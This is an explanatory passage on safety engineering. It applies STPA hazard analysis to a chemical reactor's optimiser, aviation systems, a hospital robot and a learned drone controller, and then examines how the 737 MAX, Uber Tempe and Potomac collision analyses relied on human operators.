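Each controller, human or machine, has a process model, which is its set of assumptions about the system. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) lists three parts of a process model: the current state, the ways that state can change, and the relationships between variables. For example, the operator may believe that the optimiser is in automatic mode, that it changes mode only when she tells it to, and that more flow lowers the temperature.

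The analyst can use process models to check whether the feedback is sufficient. The operator is responsible for setting the flow in advisory mode, so she has to know which mode the optimiser is in, and the screen has to show this in a way she will notice. The table also shows a gap in her feedback, because the optimiser receives the actual flow while she sees only whatever figure the optimiser displays.

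An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or holds it for the wrong length of time. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, which also uses a chemical reactor, divides each of these actions into the controller, the command, whether the controller gives it, and the context. The context is essential because reducing the cooling flow, for example, is routine on a cool day but dangerous when the reactor is warming.

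| Type | Optimiser | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not raise the flow when the reaction gives off more heat | Does not adjust the flow when the optimiser is in advisory mode and the reactor is warming |
| Given | Lowers the flow to save water when the reactor is warming, or raises it so far that unreacted liquid builds up | Switches the optimiser to automatic in conditions outside its training, or sets the flow too low for the heat of the reaction |
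| Mistimed | Raises the flow only when the reactor is heating too fast for the water to catch up | Opens emergency cooling after the reaction has begun to run away |
| Held for the wrong length of time | Keeps the flow low after the feed rate has gone back up | Closes emergency cooling while the reactor is still too hot |

The last entry in the operator's column is the event the team left out when it estimated her chance of failure. It comes up here because the analyst has to consider all four types for every command. It also gives engineers a constraint they can build into the equipment: the emergency valve must not close until two separate sensors show that the reactor has cooled.

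The analyst then writes loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. The feedback may be wrong, late or missing. The process model may be out of date, the rule for choosing a command may be flawed, or two controllers may give conflicting orders. STPA also covers component failures, such as a stuck valve that fails to carry out a correct command.

### A change of mode with nothing broken

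The engineers who trained the optimiser had no records for cooling water above 24 °C, so they specified that it switch to advisory mode at that temperature. On a hot afternoon, the following happens.

1. At 15:02 the cooling water passes 24 °C and the optimiser switches to advisory mode. The valve stays where it was. On the screen, the word "AUTO" changes to "ADVISE", but no alarm sounds, because the designers regarded the change as normal.
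2. The operator is signing a permit. She last looked at the screen at 15:00 and believes that the optimiser is still setting the flow.
3. Warmer water removes less heat, so the reactor begins to warm. The optimiser recommends a higher flow, and the figure appears where the screen shows the actual flow in automatic mode. The actual flow has not dropped, so the low-flow alarm stays silent.
4. At 15:10 the reactor reaches 145 °C and the temperature alarm sounds. The operator sees the flow figure rising and concludes that the optimiser is already correcting the temperature, as it has many times before. She decides to wait.
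5. At 15:20 the reactor reaches 160 °C and the trip cuts off the feed.

Every sensor, valve and alarm worked, and the optimiser followed its specification. The operator waited because her process model had been out of date for 18 minutes. Waiting would have been sensible in automatic mode, but in advisory mode, not adjusting the flow was an unsafe control action.

The trip prevented a runaway, but the plant's design also relied on the operator as a protection layer. The change of mode ended automatic control of the cooling and misled the operator who was supposed to compensate. An engineer could add "operator misreads the mode" to a fault tree, but she would not find it by listing components and their failures.

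The scenario suggests three constraints. The screen must never show the recommended flow in place of the actual flow, an alarm must sound when the optimiser leaves automatic mode, and the old programmed controller must take control of the valve if the operator does not do so within a minute. The third is the most dependable because it does not require her attention. On-screen reminders made no significant difference to the students in Skitka's experiments, and a new alarm would have to compete with all the others.

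### How the operator forms beliefs and chooses actions

An analysis that finds the operator was wrong about the mode should also explain why she was wrong. In her 2017 MIT master's thesis, *Engineering for Humans*, Megan France worked with John Thomas on an extension of STPA that divides the human controller into parts. The analyst considers how the operator chooses an action, what she believes about the equipment's state, behaviour or surroundings, and how she came to believe it. France applied the extension to automated parking systems, but it can also be used for the reactor.

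| Part of the model | The operator at 15:10 | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of action | Waits, because the optimiser usually corrects small rises | Practise cases in which waiting is wrong |
| Belief about the state | The optimiser is in automatic mode | Sound an alarm when it leaves that mode |
| Belief about behaviour | It changes mode only when told to | Teach operators when it changes mode by itself |
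| Belief about surroundings | The cooling water is at its usual temperature | Display the water temperature |
| Updating of beliefs | Reads a recommended flow as an actual one | Separate the two figures |

The extension helps a team avoid prescribing training for every problem. Training could correct the operator's belief about how the optimiser behaves, but it would do little about a figure whose meaning changes without warning. The entries in the middle column are guesses until somebody tests them, which the plant could do in a simulator by stopping the exercise at the alarm and asking operators which mode the optimiser is in.

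### The evaluation for US aviation

The most extensive test of STPA in aviation is a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and described in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). Specialists from the FAA, EASA, ICAO, NASA and Brazil's aviation authority learned the method and applied it to aircraft systems that had already passed the standard safety assessments. They then compared their findings with in-service events that nobody had told them about.

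One of these systems protects against an engine stuck at high thrust. If the pilots pull back the thrust levers on the runway and the engine stays at high thrust, software shuts it down. The same shutdown command would be unsafe in flight. vanHoudt and Thomas, in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (2025), show how an analyst traces what could cause it there. The software would give the command in flight if its process model wrongly showed that the aircraft was on the ground and the engine was stuck at high thrust, so the analyst looks for ways the signals could produce both errors without a failure.

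The project found serious design flaws in systems that were already flying. In one case, if a pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions, three systems could interact and shut down both engines even though none of the systems had failed. Van Houdt and Thomas also report that protection software of this kind shut down both engines of an aircraft on two occasions, in 2016 and 2018, though neither led to an accident. After the 2018 event, the crew could not restart the engines on the runway, and maintenance staff could not find the problem because no component had failed. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, an STPA published by the engine maker Rolls-Royce in 2014 had already found the same flaws in an equivalent system, after two years of flight testing had missed them.

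All the specialists said that STPA was a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about software and people. Sixty-nine percent said it would have caught the problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, 6 percent said it would not, and 25 percent gave no answer. These percentages would fit a panel of 16, in which case only one person said no.

These opinions are weak evidence, since Thomas helped write both the STPA handbook and the evaluation. The matches with real events are more persuasive, because the 2014 analysis came before the events. However, we cannot tell from two matches how many dangerous flaws STPA misses, or how many of its scenarios would never occur. Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that the project did not cover a full certification, and that STPA teams have limited success without an experienced facilitator.

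Earlier comparisons have similar strengths and weaknesses. Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. Thomas's tutorial describes a blood gas analyser for which an existing analysis of component failures listed 75 causes of accidents. A master's student using STPA found 175, including nine scenarios that had led to a product recall. A count like this depends partly on how finely each analyst divides the causes. A blind study by the Electric Power Research Institute is better evidence. The analysts did not know that an accident had happened, and only those using STPA found how it could occur.

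ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) includes guidance on STPA for safety experts. The FAA had no guidance of its own for companies that wanted to submit an STPA when Thomas and Van Houdt wrote their report.

### A hospital robot and a learned drone controller

STPA can also be used before a system is finished. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a prototype called MammoBot, whose two robotic arms support patients who cannot hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot provide this support themselves because of the radiation, so the patient, radiographer and robot have to coordinate their actions while the robot is touching the patient.

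Stefanakos and colleagues combined STPA with SHARD, a method in which analysts consider how each service of a computer system might be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. SHARD adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), long used in the chemical industry, which applies words such as "more" and "less" to the flows in a plant. The team found that many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states, so they set requirements that make safety less dependent on people acting at the right moment. For example, the robot's workflow allows an X-ray only after checks on the patient's posture and the system's readiness, and approval from the radiographer.

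The finding fits Leveson's theory, but the methods partly explain it. Analysts who must consider "early" and "late" for every action will find many timing hazards. The study therefore shows that such hazards are plausible in this design, but not how often they would injure anyone.

If the controller is learned, the analyst can still list its unsafe actions but may not be able to explain why it would take one, because there are no written rules to read.

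Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted the method to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a score for its actions. They tried it on a simulated delivery drone, dividing its mission into phases, such as avoiding obstacles and landing, and listing the unsafe actions for each. They looked for loss scenarios through experiments instead of reasoning about the control loop, flying the drone past a tree in increasing wind.

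| Wind speed | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With no wind, every flight past a single tree succeeded, but the drone still broke the STPA constraint that it must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The success rate alone would not have shown this, but the researchers also measured distance because of the constraint.

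Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s. That conclusion is generous, because if they flew it 20 times at that speed, as they did in the cases they plotted, one flight failed, and the true failure rate could be as high as about one in five. They planned to retrain the drone in stronger winds but published no results of this. They acknowledge that their tests can miss rare cases and identify only correlations between conditions and failures. Similar tests of the reactor's optimiser could vary the water temperature and the feed rate, but they would not cover combinations that nobody thought to try.

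### Hollnagel's alternative

STPA's main rival is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) of Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher. Hollnagel starts from everyday work, which usually succeeds because people constantly adjust to shortages of time, staff and information. The analyst describes each activity by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls, then examines how it varies from day to day and how these variations could reinforce each other. At the reactor, a shift handover might be brief, a permit might take longer than usual and the cooling water might be a little warm. Each of these is common and harmless on its own, but together they could leave nobody watching when the optimiser changes mode. FRAM is useful for learning how a shift really works, including the informal habits that keep the plant safe. It is less useful to an engineer designing the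 optimiser, because it does not list the conditions in which each command must or must not occur.

### Missing probabilities, long lists and reliance on the analyst

STPA does not produce probabilities, so its list of scenarios cannot show whether the plant meets the reactor owner's limit on how often a fatal accident may happen. Leveson and Thomas reply that probability calculations assume random failures, and that software and people do not fail randomly. Given the same inputs and internal state, ordinary software does the same thing every time, so a failure rate borrowed from pumps would be misleading.

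This is a fair criticism of many published figures, but engineers can still estimate how often the conditions that lead to an unsafe action occur. Plant staff can count the afternoons when the cooling water rises above 24 °C, and simulator exercises can show roughly how often operators miss the change of mode. STPA is therefore most useful before engineers calculate the protection layers. It can reveal that one event disables two of them, in which case the engineer should not multiply their failure probabilities.

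Another objection is that STPA produces too much output. Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025) report in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* that analysing a complex system, such as helicopter operations, can produce up to a few thousand requirements. Leveson and Thomas's answer is to begin with a few controllers and broad commands and add detail later. A team may still have to decide what to fix first.

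*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks the unsafe control actions found in a study of electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. The team identified 318, including one in which an aerodrome keeps an aircraft waiting in the air for too long when its battery is nearly empty. They multiplied the severity of the worst resulting loss, on a scale from 1 to 20, by a factor for the controller's influence. Experts separately scored how critical each action was and how easily somebody could control or detect it. The team then used a computer to vary the scores at random and check whether the ranking was stable. The method marked 110 of the 318 actions as high priority.

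In their companion study, Chen and colleagues ranked the resulting requirements. They combined the priority of the unsafe action with a score for the requirement itself:

score = 0.4 × type of measure + 0.3 × gap in regulation + 0.15 × time + 0.15 × cost.

Measures that remove the cause score highest for type, and training and written procedures score lowest. Measures also score higher if they are quick, cheap or not covered by existing rules. This work contributed to a publication by the UK Civil Aviation Authority.

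The rankings help a team schedule its work, but they are less objective than the simulations may make them seem. Varying the scores shows whether small changes would alter the order, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share. The severity scale also includes business interests, scoring a complete loss of customer satisfaction at 16 and minor injuries at 10. A safety manager should examine such choices before accepting the list, and should not ignore an unsafe action because it ranks low.

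The results also depend on who does the analysis. *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (2024), a NASA presentation, describes hazard analysis, including HAZOP and STPA, as "guided human enumeration". *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) describes a multi-year, government-funded project that was not producing the expected results even though its team was experienced and highly educated. An auditor checked the project against SAE J3307, a 2025 standard that defines the steps of an STPA and what each step should deliver.

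Defenders reply that every hazard analysis method depends on skill, and that STPA at least gives analysts a fixed set of combinations to work through. Thomas and Van Houdt also report that, in the engine-control case, practitioners with standard training consistently found the flaws that other teams had missed. This is encouraging, but their account relies on Thomas's own earlier presentation. A stronger test would have independent teams analyse the same unfamiliar system, as the second nuclear simulator study did for estimates of human error.

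A standard can help an auditor confirm that a team has completed each step, but the team still has to know how the equipment behaves. Identifying the reactor scenario depends on somebody knowing that the optimiser can leave automatic mode by itself. If nobody from the supplier attends the meetings, the team could draw a control structure with only one mode, fill in every table correctly and never find the problem.

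## Accidents in which the safety analysis relied on the operator

A team may know how its equipment can go wrong but leave the hazard in place because it assumes the operator will handle it. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019, and with an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how both companies had dealt with the risk.

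### How the assumption changes a rating

Aircraft engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each function could go wrong and rates each one by its worst effect on the aircraft. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much backup the function needs. Boeing's safety analysis of the 737 MAX trim system, which the FAA (2022) released, quotes the European and US rules side by side. The table gives the upper three European classes and the figures engineers commonly use for them.

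| Class | Worst effect | How rare it must be | Usual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control or backup, or more work for the crew | Remote | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A few serious injuries or deaths, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | Extremely improbable, and never the result of a single failure | Once in a billion flight hours |

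Suppose the reactor's team rates the severity of the failure "the controller shuts the cooling valve for no reason". If the technician always opens emergency cooling in time, the worst effect is a spoiled batch, and one temperature sensor is enough. If she sometimes doesn't, the worst effect is several deaths, and the plant needs a second sensor. When the team counted her as a protection layer, the analysis listed her chance of failure on its own line, where an auditor could dispute it. A severity rating has no such line, so if the team rates the worst effect as a spoiled batch, it in effect sets her chance of failure at zero.

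The aviation figures imply that crews must be very reliable. Suppose a failure rated "major" happens once in 100,000 flight hours, and the aircraft crashes whenever the crew mishandles it. To keep these crashes to one in a billion flight hours, crews can mishandle no more than one in 10,000 of these failures. The SPAR-H estimate of the reactor technician's error probability, given adequate time and no other difficulties, was 0.011, about a hundred times higher.

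### MCAS and its rating

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing therefore added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version of MCAS worked.

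1. MCAS was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
2. It used the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
3. If the angle passed a threshold, it moved the stabilizer to lower the nose. In the accidents, the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel.
5. If they did so and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

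The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), on the aircraft's return to service, lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and even move the stabilizer as far as it could. It rated this hazard "major" in normal flight. The rating assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and be able to counter it with the normal controls, would not need exceptional skill or strength, would immediately trim away any extra force on the controls, and would follow the procedures they had memorised. The relevant procedure, for a runaway stabilizer, includes switching off the electric trim with two cutout switches and trimming with a hand wheel.

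Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with US rules and guidance. In its flight test guide, the FAA assumed that a pilot would take "immediate action" to reduce the forces. Because the hazard was rated "major", Boeing could let one sensor trigger MCAS. The European rule would have prohibited this if the hazard had been rated "catastrophic", because one failed sensor could then have caused the loss of the aircraft.

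Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. However, the engineers did not simulate a false sensor reading, which also sets off the stick shaker (a stall warning that vibrates the control column) and makes the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit show different values. The NTSB found none of these additional effects in the trim system assessment it reviewed.

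### Three flights with a false reading

The fault first appeared on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and the captain's stick shaker operated for the whole flight. After the flaps retracted, MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose, and the crew raised it each time until they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, turned it back on, and turned it off again when the problem returned. The crew went through three checklists and finished the flight with manual trim. Afterwards the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the control feel system. The NTSB's account of his report does not mention the automatic trim.

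The aircraft's next flight, with a different crew, was Lion Air 610 on 29 October 2018. The same reading produced the same alerts. The pilots countered the first two MCAS movements and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

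Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false reading and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. The captain only partly countered the first MCAS movement and then countered the second, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, according to the flight data, used them. With the trim off, they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, someone briefly used the electric trim, so the switches were probably on again. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again, and all 157 people on board died.

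The NTSB points out that the crews on all three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. The crews were working hard throughout and were not complacent. The alerts added to their workload and made it harder to tell which procedure to follow first. Unreliable airspeed and disagreeing altitudes each have their own checklist, and neither addresses the stabilizer. A false stall warning also suggests lowering the nose, which is what MCAS was doing.

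### What Boeing could have known

Boeing could have tested the combined alerts without predicting either accident. Its engineers knew which systems used the angle-of-attack sensor, so they could have fed a false reading into the simulator and watched every display. US rules already required alerts to be understandable when several occur together, and safety analyses to consider the crew's warning cues.

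The NTSB also cites earlier warnings. In 1996, an FAA team reported that secondary alerts could make it hard for a crew to identify the main failure. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. In 2009, an Air France Airbus crashed into the Atlantic after a series of failure messages that did not help the crew identify the blocked airspeed probes.

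The best evidence that Boeing could have questioned its rating comes from a 2012 simulator test. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in the test and had described the result as catastrophic. Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), a commentator's blog post, asks why Boeing did not rate the hazard higher when repeated activations gave MCAS in effect unlimited authority. The post was written after the crashes, but Boeing could have analysed the repeated activations beforehand because they were part of the design.

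Other claims rely on hindsight. A simulator test with all the alerts might have gone well, especially with test pilots who expected a fault, and one of the three crews did land safely. Nobody could have calculated from the available data how often airline crews would fail. That was a reason to treat their response as uncertain, but Boeing assumed in its rating that they would respond reliably.

The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reconsider its 737 MAX assessments in light of all the alerts that could accompany a failure, to require the same of manufacturers of other large aircraft, and to alert foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and then write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations were to set design standards for systems that show a crew which problem to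 deal with first, and to require that aircraft have them.

### The case for blaming pilots and maintenance

Another view is that the aircraft was flyable and that poor training and maintenance caused the accidents. The previous Lion Air crew survived the same fault by using an existing procedure. The Indonesian investigators' final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), gives this view some support. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, it found that the sensor was miscalibrated, that nobody had detected this, and that the pilots' training and coordination were poor. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, which covers an advance copy of the report, adds that the airline should have grounded the aircraft after earlier faults and that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs.

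The same report also blames the single-sensor design, Boeing's assumptions about pilots and inadequate documentation. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) explains that the report lists nine contributing factors and treats Boeing as the catalyst, but concludes that the accident would not have happened without the others. When the NTSB announced its 2019 recommendations, it stated that they did not analyse the pilots' actions, so they do not settle how much the crews contributed. When Ethiopia published its final report on the Ethiopian Airlines accident in December 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but objected that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures.

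The evidence about pilots and maintenance helps explain why these two aircraft crashed and others did not, but it does less to justify the safety analysis. An aircraft sold around the world will sometimes have a badly calibrated sensor and a crew with average or poor training, so a safety analysis has to allow for both at once. Even the crew that survived did not respond immediately, and the captain switched the trim back on before he was sure of the cause. Better training would have made a crash less likely, but comparing the two sensors could have stopped MCAS from acting on the false reading.

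### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

Uber was developing a self-driving system and testing it on public roads in modified Volvos, with a safety driver at the wheel. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, one of the Volvos was travelling at about 44 mph in Tempe, Arizona, when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road ahead of it, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the system's own data to reconstruct what it did.

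| Seconds before impact | What the system took her to be | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Alternated between the two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Would stay still |
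| 2.5 | Bicycle | Would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Would stay still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ended; sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected her early enough for the system to respond, but the software never identified that she was crossing. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals, although it could have predicted such a path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

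Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms, since a developing system that brakes hard for hazards that do not exist could cause accidents. During the delay, the system could check the hazard and the safety driver could take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. If, after the delay, the system could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually rather than brake as hard as it could to reduce the force of the impact.

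Removing the delay would not have been enough to fix this. The system limited its braking to 7 m/s² and the rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Predicting her path brought the larger gain. In Uber's simulation of the crash with later software, the system classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

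### One safety driver and few other safeguards

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. It did this because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. With its automatic braking on, the car avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but an independent British test with a dummy also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

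Uber had also removed a second person from the car about five months earlier. One employee used to watch the road while another recorded events on a laptop. Uber then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the safety driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB considers the second person a lost safeguard. Skitka's student pairs missed as many failures as students working alone, so a second person might not have spotted the pedestrian. But a colleague in the next seat would have made it much harder for the driver to stream a television show on her phone, as she was doing.

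The operator spent 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. One glance, on an earlier lap, lasted 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Her last long glance began about six seconds before the impact and ended one second before it. She started to turn the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

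The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. It therefore named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's light oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs.

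Uber's test division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. Uber applied its rules unevenly. It had a drug-testing policy but never tested this driver, even after the crash. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

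A basic safety management system would have required someone to ask what safeguards remained if the driver looked away. Uber had the information to answer that question. Its training used dummies to simulate pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and its drivers routinely encountered real pedestrians doing so. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its occasional checks of the recordings caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, treating the problem as one of individual discipline. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and this driver had completed it 73 times, the kind of long, uneventful experience linked to complacency in the experiments.

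A good analysis would have shown that each of Uber's decisions left more for the same driver to do. It would also have shown that neither the braking delay nor the loss of the Volvo's braking was acceptable if she might be looking elsewhere, even though Uber had a technical reason for switching that system off. Uber could not have foreseen the exact sequence of classifications, or that this driver would watch television that night, but the analysis did not require it to. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed the radar frequencies so that the Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the delay, put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Uber was able to make these changes within nine months, although it limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

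### Reforms since the accidents

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares the two sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It also lowers the nose only once for each genuine high-angle event. These changes reduce the aircraft's dependence on the crew.

The FAA did not revise its general rule on system safety assessments for large aircraft until August 2024, following recommendations that an advisory committee had made long before the crashes. The old US text required only that failures preventing safe flight be "extremely improbable" and that lesser ones be "improbable". The new text is close to the European version. It has three classes of failure and explicitly requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe. As of 2026, it applies to new designs and to major changes to existing ones, but it does not reopen earlier approvals.

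This reform would probably not have changed the rating of MCAS. Boeing also had to satisfy the European rule, and it concluded in the analysis that the FAA released that the trim system complied with both. The ban on single failures applies only to hazards that engineers have rated catastrophic, and the assumption about pilots had kept the rating at "major". The NTSB's recommendation to test such assumptions addresses the problem more directly. The FAA has sponsored research on the subject, including *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), but this research does not oblige manufacturers to test their assumptions.

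The second reform covers the manufacturer as an organisation. Congress ordered it in 2020, and in April 2024 the FAA required companies that both design and build an aircraft, engine or propeller to have a safety management system. Under the timetable set then, existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to put it fully into operation. Boeing already had a voluntary system, but in February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's managers and staff had different views of its safety culture, and that many employees did not understand the system. The FAA can enforce a legal requirement to have a system, but the requirement cannot ensure that employees use it well.

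No comparable federal rule followed the Tempe crash. The NTSB asked the US road safety regulator to require safety assessments from developers and to evaluate each one. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 developers had submitted an assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB also asked Uber to complete the safety management system it had begun. Uber expected this to take until 2024, but it sold its self-driving division in January 2021.

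## Monitoring a system in service and managing changes to it

Boeing and Uber learned from fatal accidents that they had been wrong about their operators. A safety management system should catch such mistakes earlier, while the equipment is in use. Somebody has to look for them, because they can go unnoticed for years. Suppose the reactor's technician misses half of her alarms, but the team assumed she would miss one in ten. The trip will still stop nearly every runaway, so the plant will look as safe as before.

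### Reports, recordings, indicators and audits

Many US airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which pilots report hazards and their own mistakes. A committee of representatives from management, the union and the regulator reviews each report, and nobody may use an accepted report as grounds for discipline. The committee rejects late reports and those that involve gross negligence or deliberate falsification. Since 1976, NASA has run a separate system for the whole industry that keeps the identity of those who report confidential. Reports can explain why something happened, but they cover only what people notice and choose to report.

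Flight-data monitoring covers the flights that nobody reports. The airline downloads data from its aircraft, and software searches for values outside set limits, such as too steep a descent. The reactor's control system could similarly record how long the technician takes to respond to each alarm. If she responded too late to 12 alarms out of 50, the team should doubt its estimate that she is late for one in ten. If that estimate were right, the probability of 12 or more late responses in 50 alarms would be only about 0.003.

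A leading indicator is a measurement that can worsen before anyone is harmed, such as the number of overdue tests on the trip. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened. Companies have often relied on the wrong lagging indicator. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a low rate of personal injuries had reassured managers. The American Petroleum Institute later published a scheme that also counts leaks, demands on safety equipment and lapses in maintenance.

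Audits compare practice with the written rules. An auditor can find that nobody follows a procedure, but must then ask why, and whether the procedure would work if people followed it. A line operations safety audit goes further by having a trained observer sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record, in confidence, how the crew copes.

### The collision over the Potomac

US aviation had all of these sources on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (NTSB, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the data had shown beforehand.

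The jet, flown by PSA Airlines, was descending to runway 33 at night. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published route along the east bank of the river with a ceiling of 200 feet. A helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below an aircraft on the normal glidepath to runway 33, or less if it strayed towards the middle of the river. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

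One controller was handling both the airliners and the helicopters. He twice approved the helicopter crew's request for visual separation, under which pilots take responsibility for seeing and avoiding other traffic. The crew told him they had the jet in sight, but the flight recordings indicate that they did not know they were about to collide. He also told them to pass behind the jet, but they did not hear the instruction because someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at the same moment.

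### What the data showed and who could see them

The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) pools data from more than 250 airlines, manufacturers and other participants. It had access to most of the sources below, but the organisations flying and controlling the aircraft each saw only some of them.

| Source | Encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport | Main holders |
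|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' confidential reports | 85 close calls, 2020–2024 | Airlines; ASIAS |
| Controllers' confidential reports | 26 close calls, 2011–2023 | FAA air traffic organisation; ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 close calls, 2013–2024 | FAA air traffic organisation; ASIAS |
| NASA's confidential system | 33 close calls, 1988–2024 | Public |
| Airliners' flight data | 5,328 traffic alerts and 78 commands to climb or descend, 2021–2024 | Airlines; ASIAS |
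| Radar, for risk review | 15,214 within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, 2021–2024 | FAA air traffic organisation; ASIAS |
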